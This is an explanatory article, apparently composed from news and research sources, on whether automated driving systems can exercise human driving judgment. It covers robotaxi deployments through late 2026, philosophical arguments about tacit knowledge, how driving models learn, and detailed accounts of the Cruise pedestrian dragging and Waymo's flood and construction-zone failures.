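# Whether machines can replace human judgment in driving among pedestrians and human drivers

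## Automated driving and the kinds of judgment it takes over

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, at least under set conditions. Operation is driverless when such a system drives and no human in the vehicle is responsible for driving. Engineers in Tsukuba, Japan, built a semi-autonomous car in 1977, and American and European research programmes followed in the 1980s, but the public could not hail a car without a driver until about 2020, when Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix. The service reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, in a limited form, Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American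 insurers fund.

These cars work in mixed traffic, sharing the road with human-driven vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. They have no radio link to most of these people, so an automated driving system (ADS) has to work out from its sensor readings what they are about to do. The dispute is about whether a machine can exercise driving judgment, which means deciding what to do when neither the sensor data nor the traffic rules settle the question. Few people now doubt that a machine can hold a lane or stop at a red light.

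### Passing a double-parked van

On a street with one lane each way and a solid line down the middle, a delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead with its hazard lights on. A human driver slows, looks past the van and goes around it. An ADS usually reaches the same result through four steps, which it repeats many times a second.

An automated car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record the scene, and on most driverless taxis radar and lidar (which uses laser pulses) measure distance and speed. Software turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and type. Many systems also match the surroundings to a stored map to locate the car. On this street, the list might include a stationary van 25 metres ahead, a courier half hidden at its rear doors and an oncoming car. It would not include anything hidden behind the van, because no sensor reaches that space.

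In the prediction step, an automated driving system (ADS) estimates where each object might go over the next few seconds, usually as several paths with a probability for each. A stopped van can be hard to classify because it may be parked or may be the last vehicle in a queue for a traffic light. Hazard lights, an empty driver's seat and clear road ahead of the van all suggest that it is parked. An ADS that mistakes a parked van for a queueing one will wait behind it indefinitely, while the opposite mistake will lead it to pull out and overtake a line of waiting cars.

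The planner is the part of the ADS that chooses the car's path and speed. In a common design it generates many candidate paths (wait, edge out for a better view, pass slowly, pass briskly) and gives each a cost, roughly of this form:

cost = (probability of a collision × the harm it would do) + penalty for breaking a rule + penalty for delay + penalty for harsh braking or swerving

The planner chooses the path with the lowest total. Engineers set the weights in this sum, or the software learns them from examples of driving. The planner relies on the earlier steps to establish whether a path is clear. Passing the van might take 30 metres at 5 metres a second, or six seconds. An oncoming car at 13 metres a second (about 30 miles an hour) covers 78 metres in that time, so the road must be clear for at least 108 metres before the ADS pulls out. If the van hides everything beyond 60 metres, the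 sensors cannot confirm that the road is clear. The car can edge out to see more, which carries some risk, or it can wait.

Control then turns the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking, and the cycle starts again. If the courier steps out half a second later, the next cycle produces a different path. Some developers train a single neural network to do most of this at once. The four steps then describe the work but no longer match separate pieces of software.

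### Levels, domains and evidence

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a scale in 2014 that sorts driving systems by how much they leave to the human. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, and at Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, such as General Motors' Super Cruise or Ford's BlueCruise, handles both, but a human must supervise at all times. A Level 3 system does not need constant supervision in some conditions, but a person must stay in the driver's seat and respond when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within set conditions, and it must bring the car to a safe stop itself if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere a human can, but no such vehicle exists, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

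The "set conditions" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and other circumstances for which the developer designed the system. Companies usually widen a domain in stages. In its post of 4 August, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) described driverless tests on Dallas freeways as the last step before carrying passengers there. Regulators and companies can also narrow a domain. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway, and a second incident followed the next day. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, and the company suspended passenger rides on freeways in every market that had them, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report.

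A domain is therefore more than an outline on a map, because the system also has to recognise construction crews and floodwater, which can appear well inside that outline. Waymo recalled vehicles in May 2026 after floodwater washed one of its cars off a road in San Antonio, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports. By October the company said it had fixed the problem.

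The safety record of supervised cars does not reliably show how safe driverless ones would be, though people often cite it as evidence for or against them. A Level 2 record depends on both the software and the human driver. If the software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99 errors in 100, the car will crash about once in 100,000 miles. Software that errs once in 10,000 miles, under a drowsy driver who catches nine errors in ten, produces the same record. Without the drivers, the first car would crash ten times as often as the second. A Level 2 crash also doesn't prove that a Level 4 system would have crashed in the same place, since the Level 2 developer may have deliberately left that situation to the driver. Supervision also creates its own dangers, and IIHS points to the fatigue of monotonous watching and to drivers who trust the technology too much.

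Crash counts for a single company's fleet can also mix driverless and supervised driving. Of the 89 Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024 that IIHS judged serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under human supervision. Only the 64 are evidence of how the system drives alone. Outside researchers can separate the two for Waymo because it voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Federal rules do not require companies to report mileage, and the other operators in the study had not published theirs.

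### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. It served 15 markets by early December, and earlier in the year it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays reporting from the technology site TechCrunch. Its fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which cites a report by the news site Semafor based on unnamed sources. Fleet size varies widely by city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, reproduces Bloomberg estimates that range from more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco to a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver.

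The numbers are firmer for California, where operators report to the Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses that data to report 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, about 51,000 a day. In new cities, Waymo first offers driverless rides to a limited list of riders and later opens them to everyone. It did so in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026) post of that day. By Waymo's own count, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car by the end of June, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

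Tesla's position changed quickly during the year. Its taxis started in Austin in mid-2025 with an employee on board, usually in the passenger seat. In August 2026 a volunteer-run tracker logged 170 Tesla rides in Austin over two weeks and found no monitor on any of them, as Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported. The same article adds a warning: some earlier rides that had looked unsupervised had a remote human driver connected to them. An empty seat alone does not establish driverless operation, because the ADS has to be doing the driving. (Remote assistance, in which a distant human advises a car that continues to drive itself, is compatible with it.)

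Since September Tesla has also carried the public in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, first in Austin and from 19 November in Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In mid-November the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). These figures are upper limits on the Texas fleets in service, because, as the article notes, a registered car may not be carrying riders. Texas Public Radio lists only Texas and Florida as places where Tesla offers driverless rides. In the San Francisco Bay Area early in 2026, a monitor still sat in the driver's seat while the software drove, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet reaches new milestone that should expel common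 complaint*, so these rides were not driverless.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs pods built without a driver's seat. According to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026), it had been giving free rides in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami when the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, cleared it in July 2026 to charge for them, and paid trips in Las Vegas could start from 10 August. The exemption lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, though the number on the road may be far lower. Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* notes that paid service in California would also need state permits.

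The most prominent driverless taxi service outside the United States is Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Baidu (2026) reported a presence in 30 cities by October, but in some of them, such as London and Hong Kong, it is only testing. Passengers ride without a driver in Shenzhen, Dubai and other cities. Baidu's reported distance of more than 390 million kilometres combines driverless and supervised travel. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Baidu's second-quarter results, gives a figure more comparable to Waymo's of more than 240 million fully driverless kilometres. That is about 150 million miles, or roughly 55 per cent of Waymo's total at midyear.

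On the evening of 31 March, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the road in Wuhan, which had been the service's largest driverless area. The city's service shut down, and the authorities suspended new licences across the industry. They began issuing permits again after a review ended in late June, and Apollo Go cars returned to Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers (employees who sit in the car and take over when the system errs), according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily found that by August residents could hail the cars again in some outer districts, but not in the crowded centre.

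### Five kinds of driving judgment

Handling the unfamiliar means acting sensibly when neither practice nor programming has supplied a ready response. The freeway incident of 6 November is a fair example. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them, and video showed a Waymo car trying to get round the patrol cars. Many human drivers have never encountered a traffic break either, but most would still understand from the police cars blocking the road that the officers want traffic to stay behind them.

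Drivers routinely anticipate what people will do. When a courier stands behind a van with a parcel under one arm, looking at a phone, a driver judges from his posture, gaze and errand whether he might step into the road, and slows before anything has happened.

Drivers have to negotiate when the other person's choice depends on their own. For example, an oncoming car and the ADS may reach the van at the same moment, with room for only one to pass. Each would go if the other gave way. People settle this by flashing their headlights, waving or edging forward a few inches. Forecasting the other car's next move is of limited use here because that move depends partly on the signal its driver gets.

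In many places a driver may cross a solid line to pass an obstruction, so somebody has to decide whether a stopped van, whose driver might return in ten seconds, counts as one. Making that decision is applying a rule, whereas a driver at a red light who creeps over the stop line to make room for an ambulance is departing from one, with nearly everyone's approval.

Ordinary driving, as well as rare emergencies, involves choosing who bears risk. Any way of passing the van, or waiting behind it, divides the danger among the people nearby, even if no collision follows. A path one metre from its side leaves the courier little room for a careless step. A path two metres away protects him but brings the car closer to a cyclist coming the other way. Waiting protects both of them but may tempt an impatient driver behind into a worse manoeuvre.

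These kinds of judgment overlap. A driver who edges forward to claim a gap, for example, is both signaling and putting risk on someone else. Separating them is still useful because different evidence bears on each. Millions of recorded miles can improve a forecast of what couriers do, but they cannot by themselves settle how long a passenger should be delayed to make a cyclist a little safer.

### Three meanings of "replace"

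The claim that a machine can replace human judgment on the road may mean only that it can perform the task, driving a car to an address without a human driver. Observation is enough to settle that claim, and it is true in the cities above, within each service's domain.

A stronger claim is that the machine performs the task at least as well as a human. Testing this claim requires statistics and a human benchmark, either a crash rate or a standard of behaviour among human drivers. Its scope can also be confusing, because a driver can be better than most people on average but worse than nearly all of them in a particular situation. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said of Waymo's crash record that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers"; four months later the California DMV called Waymo's cars an immediate danger on freeways. Both can be right, because IIHS averaged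 over four cities between 2021 and 2024, while the DMV was responding to cars that had repeatedly driven into active work zones.

The third meaning concerns answering for the result. A human driver who hits someone can explain what she saw, accept blame, pay damages, lose her licence or go to prison. After the November incidents, the DMV restricted the company, Waymo, rather than punishing the three cars. On this meaning, a perfect safety record would not show that the machine had replaced the driver, because the record does not affect who is accountable.

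Two neighbours in San Antonio might disagree about whether machines can replace drivers. One says they already have, because she rode to the airport yesterday with nobody at the wheel, while the other says they can't, because nobody in that car could have answered for a death. They may agree on every fact about the ride, the crash statistics and who would have paid the damages. She is using the first meaning and he is using the third, so more evidence about the driving would not change either one's mind. If both adopted the second meaning, they might still disagree, for example over whether performing well on average makes up for driving into a work zone where a learner would have stopped.

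## Whether driving judgment can be learned by a machine

The best-known argument that machines could never drive in traffic is decades older than driverless taxis. It starts from knowledge that people have but cannot put into words:

1. Driving judgment is tacit: good drivers exercise it without being able to say how.
2. Nobody can write tacit knowledge down as a set of rules.
3. A machine can do only what somebody has written down for it as rules.
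4. Therefore a machine cannot exercise driving judgment.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given lean, the sharpness of the curve she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi also thought that schooling in the theory of the motor car could not replace a driver's skill.

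The bicycle example also shows a weakness in premise 2. There is a rule for staying upright, even though riders cannot state it, and a machine could calculate with it. Showing that machines cannot drive in traffic would require some reason to think that nobody could ever find the rules for driving there.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that deciding whether a rule applies itself takes judgment. If an engineer writes a rule for recognising a parked van by its hazard lights, the car will soon come up behind one with a broken light. A new rule for that case will have exceptions of its own. Dreyfus held that people avoid this endless series of rules because experience lets them grasp a situation as a whole. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later described how drivers acquire this ability. A beginner changes gear at a set speed, while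 an expert responds to the road without consulting any rule.

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the labour economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane turned the argument into a forecast. They placed tasks on a scale from arithmetic, where the rules are known and computers excel, to pattern recognition, where nobody can work the rules out. Driving in traffic was their example of the hard end, because a driver handles a constant stream of sights, sounds and touch. Their hardest case was the left turn across oncoming traffic. The driver has to judge how fast each approaching car is moving, whether it is slowing, and whether someone is about to step into the street she is turning into. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce what drivers do.

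Six years later Google disclosed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles with safety drivers aboard. Driverless taxis now make the turn routinely, and it accounts for a small share of their crashes. The conclusion is therefore false, at least for this example, so one of the premises must be wrong.

In 2014 the economist David Autor thought that the obstacles to using machines for work that needs flexibility, judgment and common sense "remain immense" (Wladawsky-Berger, 2014), but he named two ways engineers were getting round Polanyi's paradox. One was to simplify the surroundings. Google's cars relied on detailed maps made in advance, which recorded kerbs, lane lines and traffic lights, so the software had less to work out while driving. The other was to let the machine learn from examples, which directly contradicts premise 3.

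### Learning from recorded driving

In imitation learning, engineers record people driving and fit a program to the recordings. Each example pairs the sensor data from one moment with the path that the human driver then took. The program is usually a neural network, a long calculation that contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It produces a path from the sensor data, the training software measures the gap between that path and the human's, and it then changes the numbers slightly to narrow the gap. Over many repetitions, training searches for the set of numbers θ that minimises

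average over all examples of distance(path from θ, human path)

A network trained on recordings of human driving can learn how large a gap a left turn needs without anyone writing a rule for it. If the recorded drivers accept gaps of seven seconds and refuse gaps of three, a network that fits the recordings well will do roughly the same, even if none of those drivers could have given either figure.

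The old argument needs premises 2 and 3 to be true under the same meaning of "rules", and they aren't. If a trained network counts as a set of rules because a computer carries out its arithmetic step by step, premise 3 is true, but premise 2 is false because training has put tacit knowledge into rules. If "rules" means only instructions that a person has formulated, premise 2 may be true, but premise 3 is false.

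Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University showed that a machine could learn to steer on a real road by copying a human driver. His small neural network, ALVINN, steered a van using camera images. It followed the road but did not deal with traffic. Pomerleau also ran into the main weakness of imitation. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so his recordings contained hardly any examples of returning to it. He had to create some by shifting the images sideways and calculating the steering that would correct the shift.

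Without such examples, small errors compound. Once the car drifts half a metre off line, the network gets a view that its training barely covered, so its next output is less reliable and may carry the car further off. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, also at Carnegie Mellon, showed in 2010 that the number of errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Suppose the network errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations and, in the worst case, gets every step wrong after its first error. Over T steps, it makes about εT²/2 errors on average, while a network that recovered from each error at once would make only εT. At ten steps a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With an error rate of one in 10,000, the network that recovers makes an average of 0.06 errors in that minute, and the one that never recovers makes 18.

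Real networks do better than this because they recover from many of their errors. The calculation still explains why a close match to recorded driving is poor evidence that a network can drive. In an open-loop test, the network proposes a path for a recorded scene, and the recording continues unchanged whatever the network proposes. The network's mistakes affect the situations it faces next only in a closed-loop test, where its outputs move the car.

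Simulation lets engineers expose a network to the consequences of its own driving without endangering anyone. The network drives a virtual car, its errors put the car in awkward positions, and engineers score what happens next. They can then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to raise its score, with penalties for collisions and harsh movements. This gives the network practice at recovering from its errors, which careful human drivers would not have supplied. However, it can only practise what the simulator contains, and simulated people are hard to make realistic. In one simulator that the chip company NVIDIA uses, the surrounding cars and pedestrians follow their recorded paths and do not brake or step back to avoid the virtual car.

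### Models that reason in words

A network trained only to copy driving may have no examples of a mattress on a freeway in its training data. But written text contains plenty about mattresses, including that they are soft and light and fall off badly loaded trucks. Vision-language-action models are attractive because they can draw on this kind of knowledge. They take in camera images, produce text about the scene and then produce a path. Developers usually start with a model already trained on huge quantities of text and pictures, and train it further on driving. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call these models particularly promising for rare and ambiguous situations in their survey of the field, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*.

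NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that the company trained on data from an 80,000-hour collection of driving recorded in 25 countries, and on 700,000 video segments paired with short explanations written by people and software. Given a new scene, the model writes a sentence or two linking a cause to a decision (nudge right to avoid the construction barriers, for example), then generates a path for the next six seconds or so. One cycle took 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the text.

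In its own tests, NVIDIA compared the model with a version trained to produce paths without explanations. The simulated tests used 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each.

| NVIDIA's measure | Paths only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Error against the human's path in hard recorded scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulated scenarios in which the car left the road | 17% (±3) | 11% (±2) |
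| Simulated scenarios with a close encounter | 4% (±3) | 3% (±2) |
| Simulated distance between such events | 0.38 km | 0.50 km |
| The same, counting only encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km | 0.87 km |

The first row makes both versions look better than they are, because each proposed six paths and NVIDIA counted only the closest. The drop in road departures looks real, though it amounts to about five scenarios out of 75. The difference in close encounters is smaller than the margins of error, and the figures in the last row are nearly the same. NVIDIA also tested the model in a car, which drove through city streets without a human taking over. NVIDIA gave no mileage, so we can't tell from the test how often the model would fail.

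Describing a rare situation in words can help a model drive through it only if the words influence the path it takes. A model could correctly describe an overturned truck and still choose a path that ignores the description. NVIDIA checked how often the manoeuvre described in the text matched the path. After imitation learning alone, the score was 0.62 out of 1. Rewarding the model for good explanations improved the explanations but lowered the score to 0.53. The score rose to 0.85 only when NVIDIA also rewarded agreement between text and path.

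An outside test was less encouraging. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean university KAIST tested four published models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. In scenes where a model's text committed it to moving left or right, they checked which side its path ended on. The path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about what chance would give. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a car that swings left round a truck and returns to its lane could finish on either side. Even so, a useful explanation ought to match the path more often than chance.

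A third model, AutoVLA, planned a path that matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, but its text had little influence on the path either. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote the text to give a different decision, the path changed less than when they deleted the text. Most likely, AutoVLA derives both the text and the path from the same images, so they agree without one guiding the other. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to changes in the text's meaning, but the largest effect of these changes was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

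Chembu, Rao and Kodate (2026) reached a compatible result with a different method in *CausalDriveBench*. They asked ten driving models questions about cause and effect in traffic scenes and measured the accuracy of the models' paths. The two were uncorrelated across the models. Vision-language-action models may still turn out to drive better than their predecessors, but as of late 2026 there is little evidence that they handle unfamiliar scenes by reasoning about them.

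### The argument from rare situations

Critics of driverless cars now mostly accept that machines can acquire tacit skill. They now argue that a learned driver is reliable only in situations close to its training data, and that streets keep producing situations unlike any in that data. Dreyfus anticipated this argument when neural networks became popular again in the 1980s. He granted that they avoided his objection to rules, but he doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it shared much of what makes people find some similarities important and others trivial.

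To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose streets can produce 1,000 kinds of odd event, each occurring once in 100 million miles on average. One of them then happens about every 100,000 miles. After 10 million miles, a fleet will not yet have met about 90 per cent of the kinds. After 271 million miles, Waymo's driverless total at midyear, it will have met all but about 7 per cent. One of those remaining will turn up roughly every 1.5 million miles, or about once a week for a service that gives half a million rides a week at three miles a ride. The real list may be far longer than 1,000, and one encounter may be too few to learn from, but many odd events may need the same response. Much of the disagreement between critics and engineers is about these unknowns.

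Variety within familiar categories adds to the problem. In *Processing of complex traffic scenes for effective steering and collision avoidance*, a psychologist's review of how people steer, Wann (2024) points out that "cyclist" covers commuters in flapping coats, riders lying back on recumbent bikes, couriers with enormous backpacks and parents towing children in a low cloth trailer. In the last case, the car must avoid the trailer, which looks nothing like a cyclist. Wann asks whether the training set contains all of these, and whether a machine would recognise them quickly enough to be of use. He doesn't claim that a machine could never recognise them all.

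Adding more ordinary driving data may bring diminishing returns. When NVIDIA raised the number of training segments from 100,000 to 500,000, the average path error of a small model fell from 1.016 to 0.880 metres. With 2 million segments, the error fell only to 0.874 metres. This is weak evidence about rare cases, because NVIDIA kept the amount of training fixed and an average over mostly ordinary driving can hide gains in those cases.

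Three critics have made this argument in different forms. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, has kept a public scorecard of his technology predictions since 2018. He has ridden in driverless taxis and accepts that they work. But he objects that the meaning of "self-driving" has shifted, since the cars still depend on remote human help when they get stuck. He also expects the remaining unusual cases to take far longer to solve than developers have promised. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who has advised the federal safety regulator, argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2023 that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgment under uncertainty. She says a neural network has no understanding of context to fall back on when the usual pattern breaks down. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since at least 2018 that neural networks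 do well within the range of their training examples and badly outside it. One of the cases he cites is a Tesla that drove into a parked jet in 2022 when its owner summoned it across an airfield.

Brooks's objection is largely about time, so a long run of trouble-free service without remote helpers would answer it. But Marcus objects to the method, and thinks engineers will have to combine neural networks with explicit reasoning, however many miles the cars have driven.

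Engineers reply that a car does not have to recognise a jet to avoid it, because it can stop for any solid object in its path. They add that after one car fails, the developer can change the software in the whole fleet within days, whereas a person who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Developers can also narrow the operational design domain to keep cars out of conditions they handle badly. Finally, engineers argue that an automated driver with strange weaknesses may still be safer overall than a human, which is how Waymo's defenders interpret its low crash rate in the IIHS study.

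Construction zones test the claim that fleets learn from failure. Wann had treated freeways as the easy part of driving, since a car there mostly has to keep its lane and avoid other vehicles. Yet Tolomia's *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 while it worked on how its cars handled construction zones. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reported that in June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because the software could let them enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that in November Waymo recalled its whole fleet, by then 4,488 cars, after some had again driven into closed freeway lanes. The update from the June recall had reached every car but did not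 cover every way of closing a lane.

In a July letter to the industry, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), complained of cars that had failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, Claims Journal reported. A driver may go months without meeting any of these, but nearly every adult knows what they mean. The revised argument is most persuasive for events like these, which a given car rarely meets but a person can handle without special training.

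### The Cruise dragging of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was stopped at a red light in San Francisco next to a human-driven Nissan. The crash that followed is unusually well documented because Cruise commissioned reports from both a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

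After the light turned green, a pedestrian started across the far side of the junction against her signal. Cruise's software correctly predicted that she would be out of the car's lane before the car arrived, and the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour, during the 2.6 seconds she spent in that lane. She walked on into the Nissan's lane and stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were now consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 miles an hour and threw her towards the Cruise car.

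The pedestrian entered the car's lane about 21 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. According to Exponent, the car would have avoided her if it had braked at that instant. The software, which had been losing track of her since the Nissan hit her, sent its braking command half a second later. By then it no longer classified her as a pedestrian and was braking for an unidentified object. The car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped.

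The Cruise car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its collision detector had wrongly classified the impact as a blow to the side of the car, partly because the car's body hid the pedestrian from the lidar. Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions to avoid blocking the road, and the misclassified impact triggered this response. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software failed to register this and set off to reach the roadside. The car dragged her for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

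The car stopped because the woman's body was resisting its movement. A wheel spun, and the software halted the car after detecting that it was not moving as it should. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never identified a person, although her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-hand camera throughout. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event, and the whole sequence surely was, but its rarity is a weak defence. Exponent itself acknowledged that an alert human driver would have been aware of some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Very few drivers have ever seen one car throw a pedestrian under another, but they would stop anyway because they know that a person who was beside the car a moment ago must still be somewhere. Critics such as Cummings see the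 failure to make this inference as a lack of understanding of context.

The case also suggests that the engineers' reply, that a car can stop for anything solid, is incomplete. Treating her as an unidentified obstacle made the car brake, though late. It didn't help the car decide whether to move again, because that depends on what the obstacle was and where it has gone.

The dragging is a poor example of learning that failed outside its training data, because the car moved off with a person underneath it in a response that Cruise's engineers had designed in advance. Machine learning had predicted that she would clear the lane, and within its terms that prediction was correct. Clearing the road after a minor bump is usually sensible, but nobody had provided for this exception, and Dreyfus said rules would always have such exceptions. Krisher (2023) reported that Cruise then recalled 950 cars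 and added the missing exception to the software, so that they would stay put in similar cases. Koopman favours a more general remedy, in which a car would wait for a remote human's assessment before moving after any collision of this kind. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over by then.

### The Atlanta floods of May 2026

In San Antonio, crews had to pull an empty Waymo car out of high water on 4 April 2026, and a flooded creek swept another away on 20 April, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). The Next Web reported that the second car detected the water on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit and slowed down, but then drove in because its software contained no condition that made water a reason to stop. Flooded roads are difficult for a planner because most water on roads is harmless, a car that stopped for every puddle would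 be useless, and depth is hard to judge from the surface.

Waymo changed the software on all its cars the same day and later recalled 3,791 of them. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reported that the change was a stopgap that tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and altered the cars' maps. In effect, Waymo had narrowed the operational design domain. It had not yet given the cars a dependable way to judge a flooded road, and it was still developing the full remedy in mid-May.

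On Wednesday 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street during a storm in Atlanta and got stuck. The company suspended its service in the city, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo's stopgap for floods relied partly on alerts from an outside agency, the National Weather Service, but the car reached the water before the agency issued any, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported.

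According to a passenger's account in the city's newspaper, AJC (2026), her taxi tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked and stopped for between five and ten minutes. A human driver who had just been stuck in one flood would have approached the next one warily. AJC also asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a flood not caused by the weather, such as one from a burst water main, and got no answer.

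People misjudge floods too. More than half of American flood drownings happen after someone drives into the water, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Weather Service has spent years telling drivers to turn around. Waymo's cars may well be no worse at this than the average motorist. But some human drivers in a storm will turn back while others go on, whereas Waymo's cars are prone to the same error because they all ran software with the same defect. Regulators therefore put the defect rate in the recalled fleet at 100 per cent. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* reports that the company eventually paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin.

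The suspension kept riders out of danger while engineers worked on the software, which is an advantage of a centrally controlled fleet. An outside commentator told Transport Topics that a lasting solution would need data on flooded roads, probably from "a lot of driving, or supervised manual driving". Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that in November, after Waymo had declared the problem fixed, water up to three feet deep covered parts of the city and several Waymo cars stalled in traffic. Waymo's cars had already struggled there during a power cut the previous December. Stopping at the edge of deep water is the right response to the water, even if the car then blocks the street, so the stalled cars alone don't show that the repair had failed.

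## Anticipating what people on the road will do

At 30 miles an hour, a car needs roughly two seconds to stop, even in an emergency. An ADS therefore has to brake and steer based on where people will be. It encounters pedestrians far more often than floods or closed freeways, but they are hard to plan for because the same person standing in the same place may do any of several things.

### Several possible paths for each person

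For each nearby person and vehicle, the prediction software starts with a short history of positions and speeds, the type of road user, the street layout and the state of any traffic lights. A single best guess based on this information can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the pedestrians who stand at a certain kerb cross at once and the other half wait. A network trained to keep its average error small would place the next one halfway between, in the middle of the lane, where almost nobody stops.

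Forecasting networks avoid this by producing several paths, each with a probability. In a public contest that Waymo started in 2021, entrants receive about one second of tracked movement and may submit up to six paths for the following eight seconds. Training needs little human labelling, because the recordings show what each person went on to do. One common method adjusts the network to reduce

distance(closest path, actual path) − log(probability given to the closest path)

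The distance term moves the nearest predicted path closer to the one the person took, and the logarithm trains the network to assign that path a higher probability. The other paths keep their shape, so they can cover what the person might have done instead.

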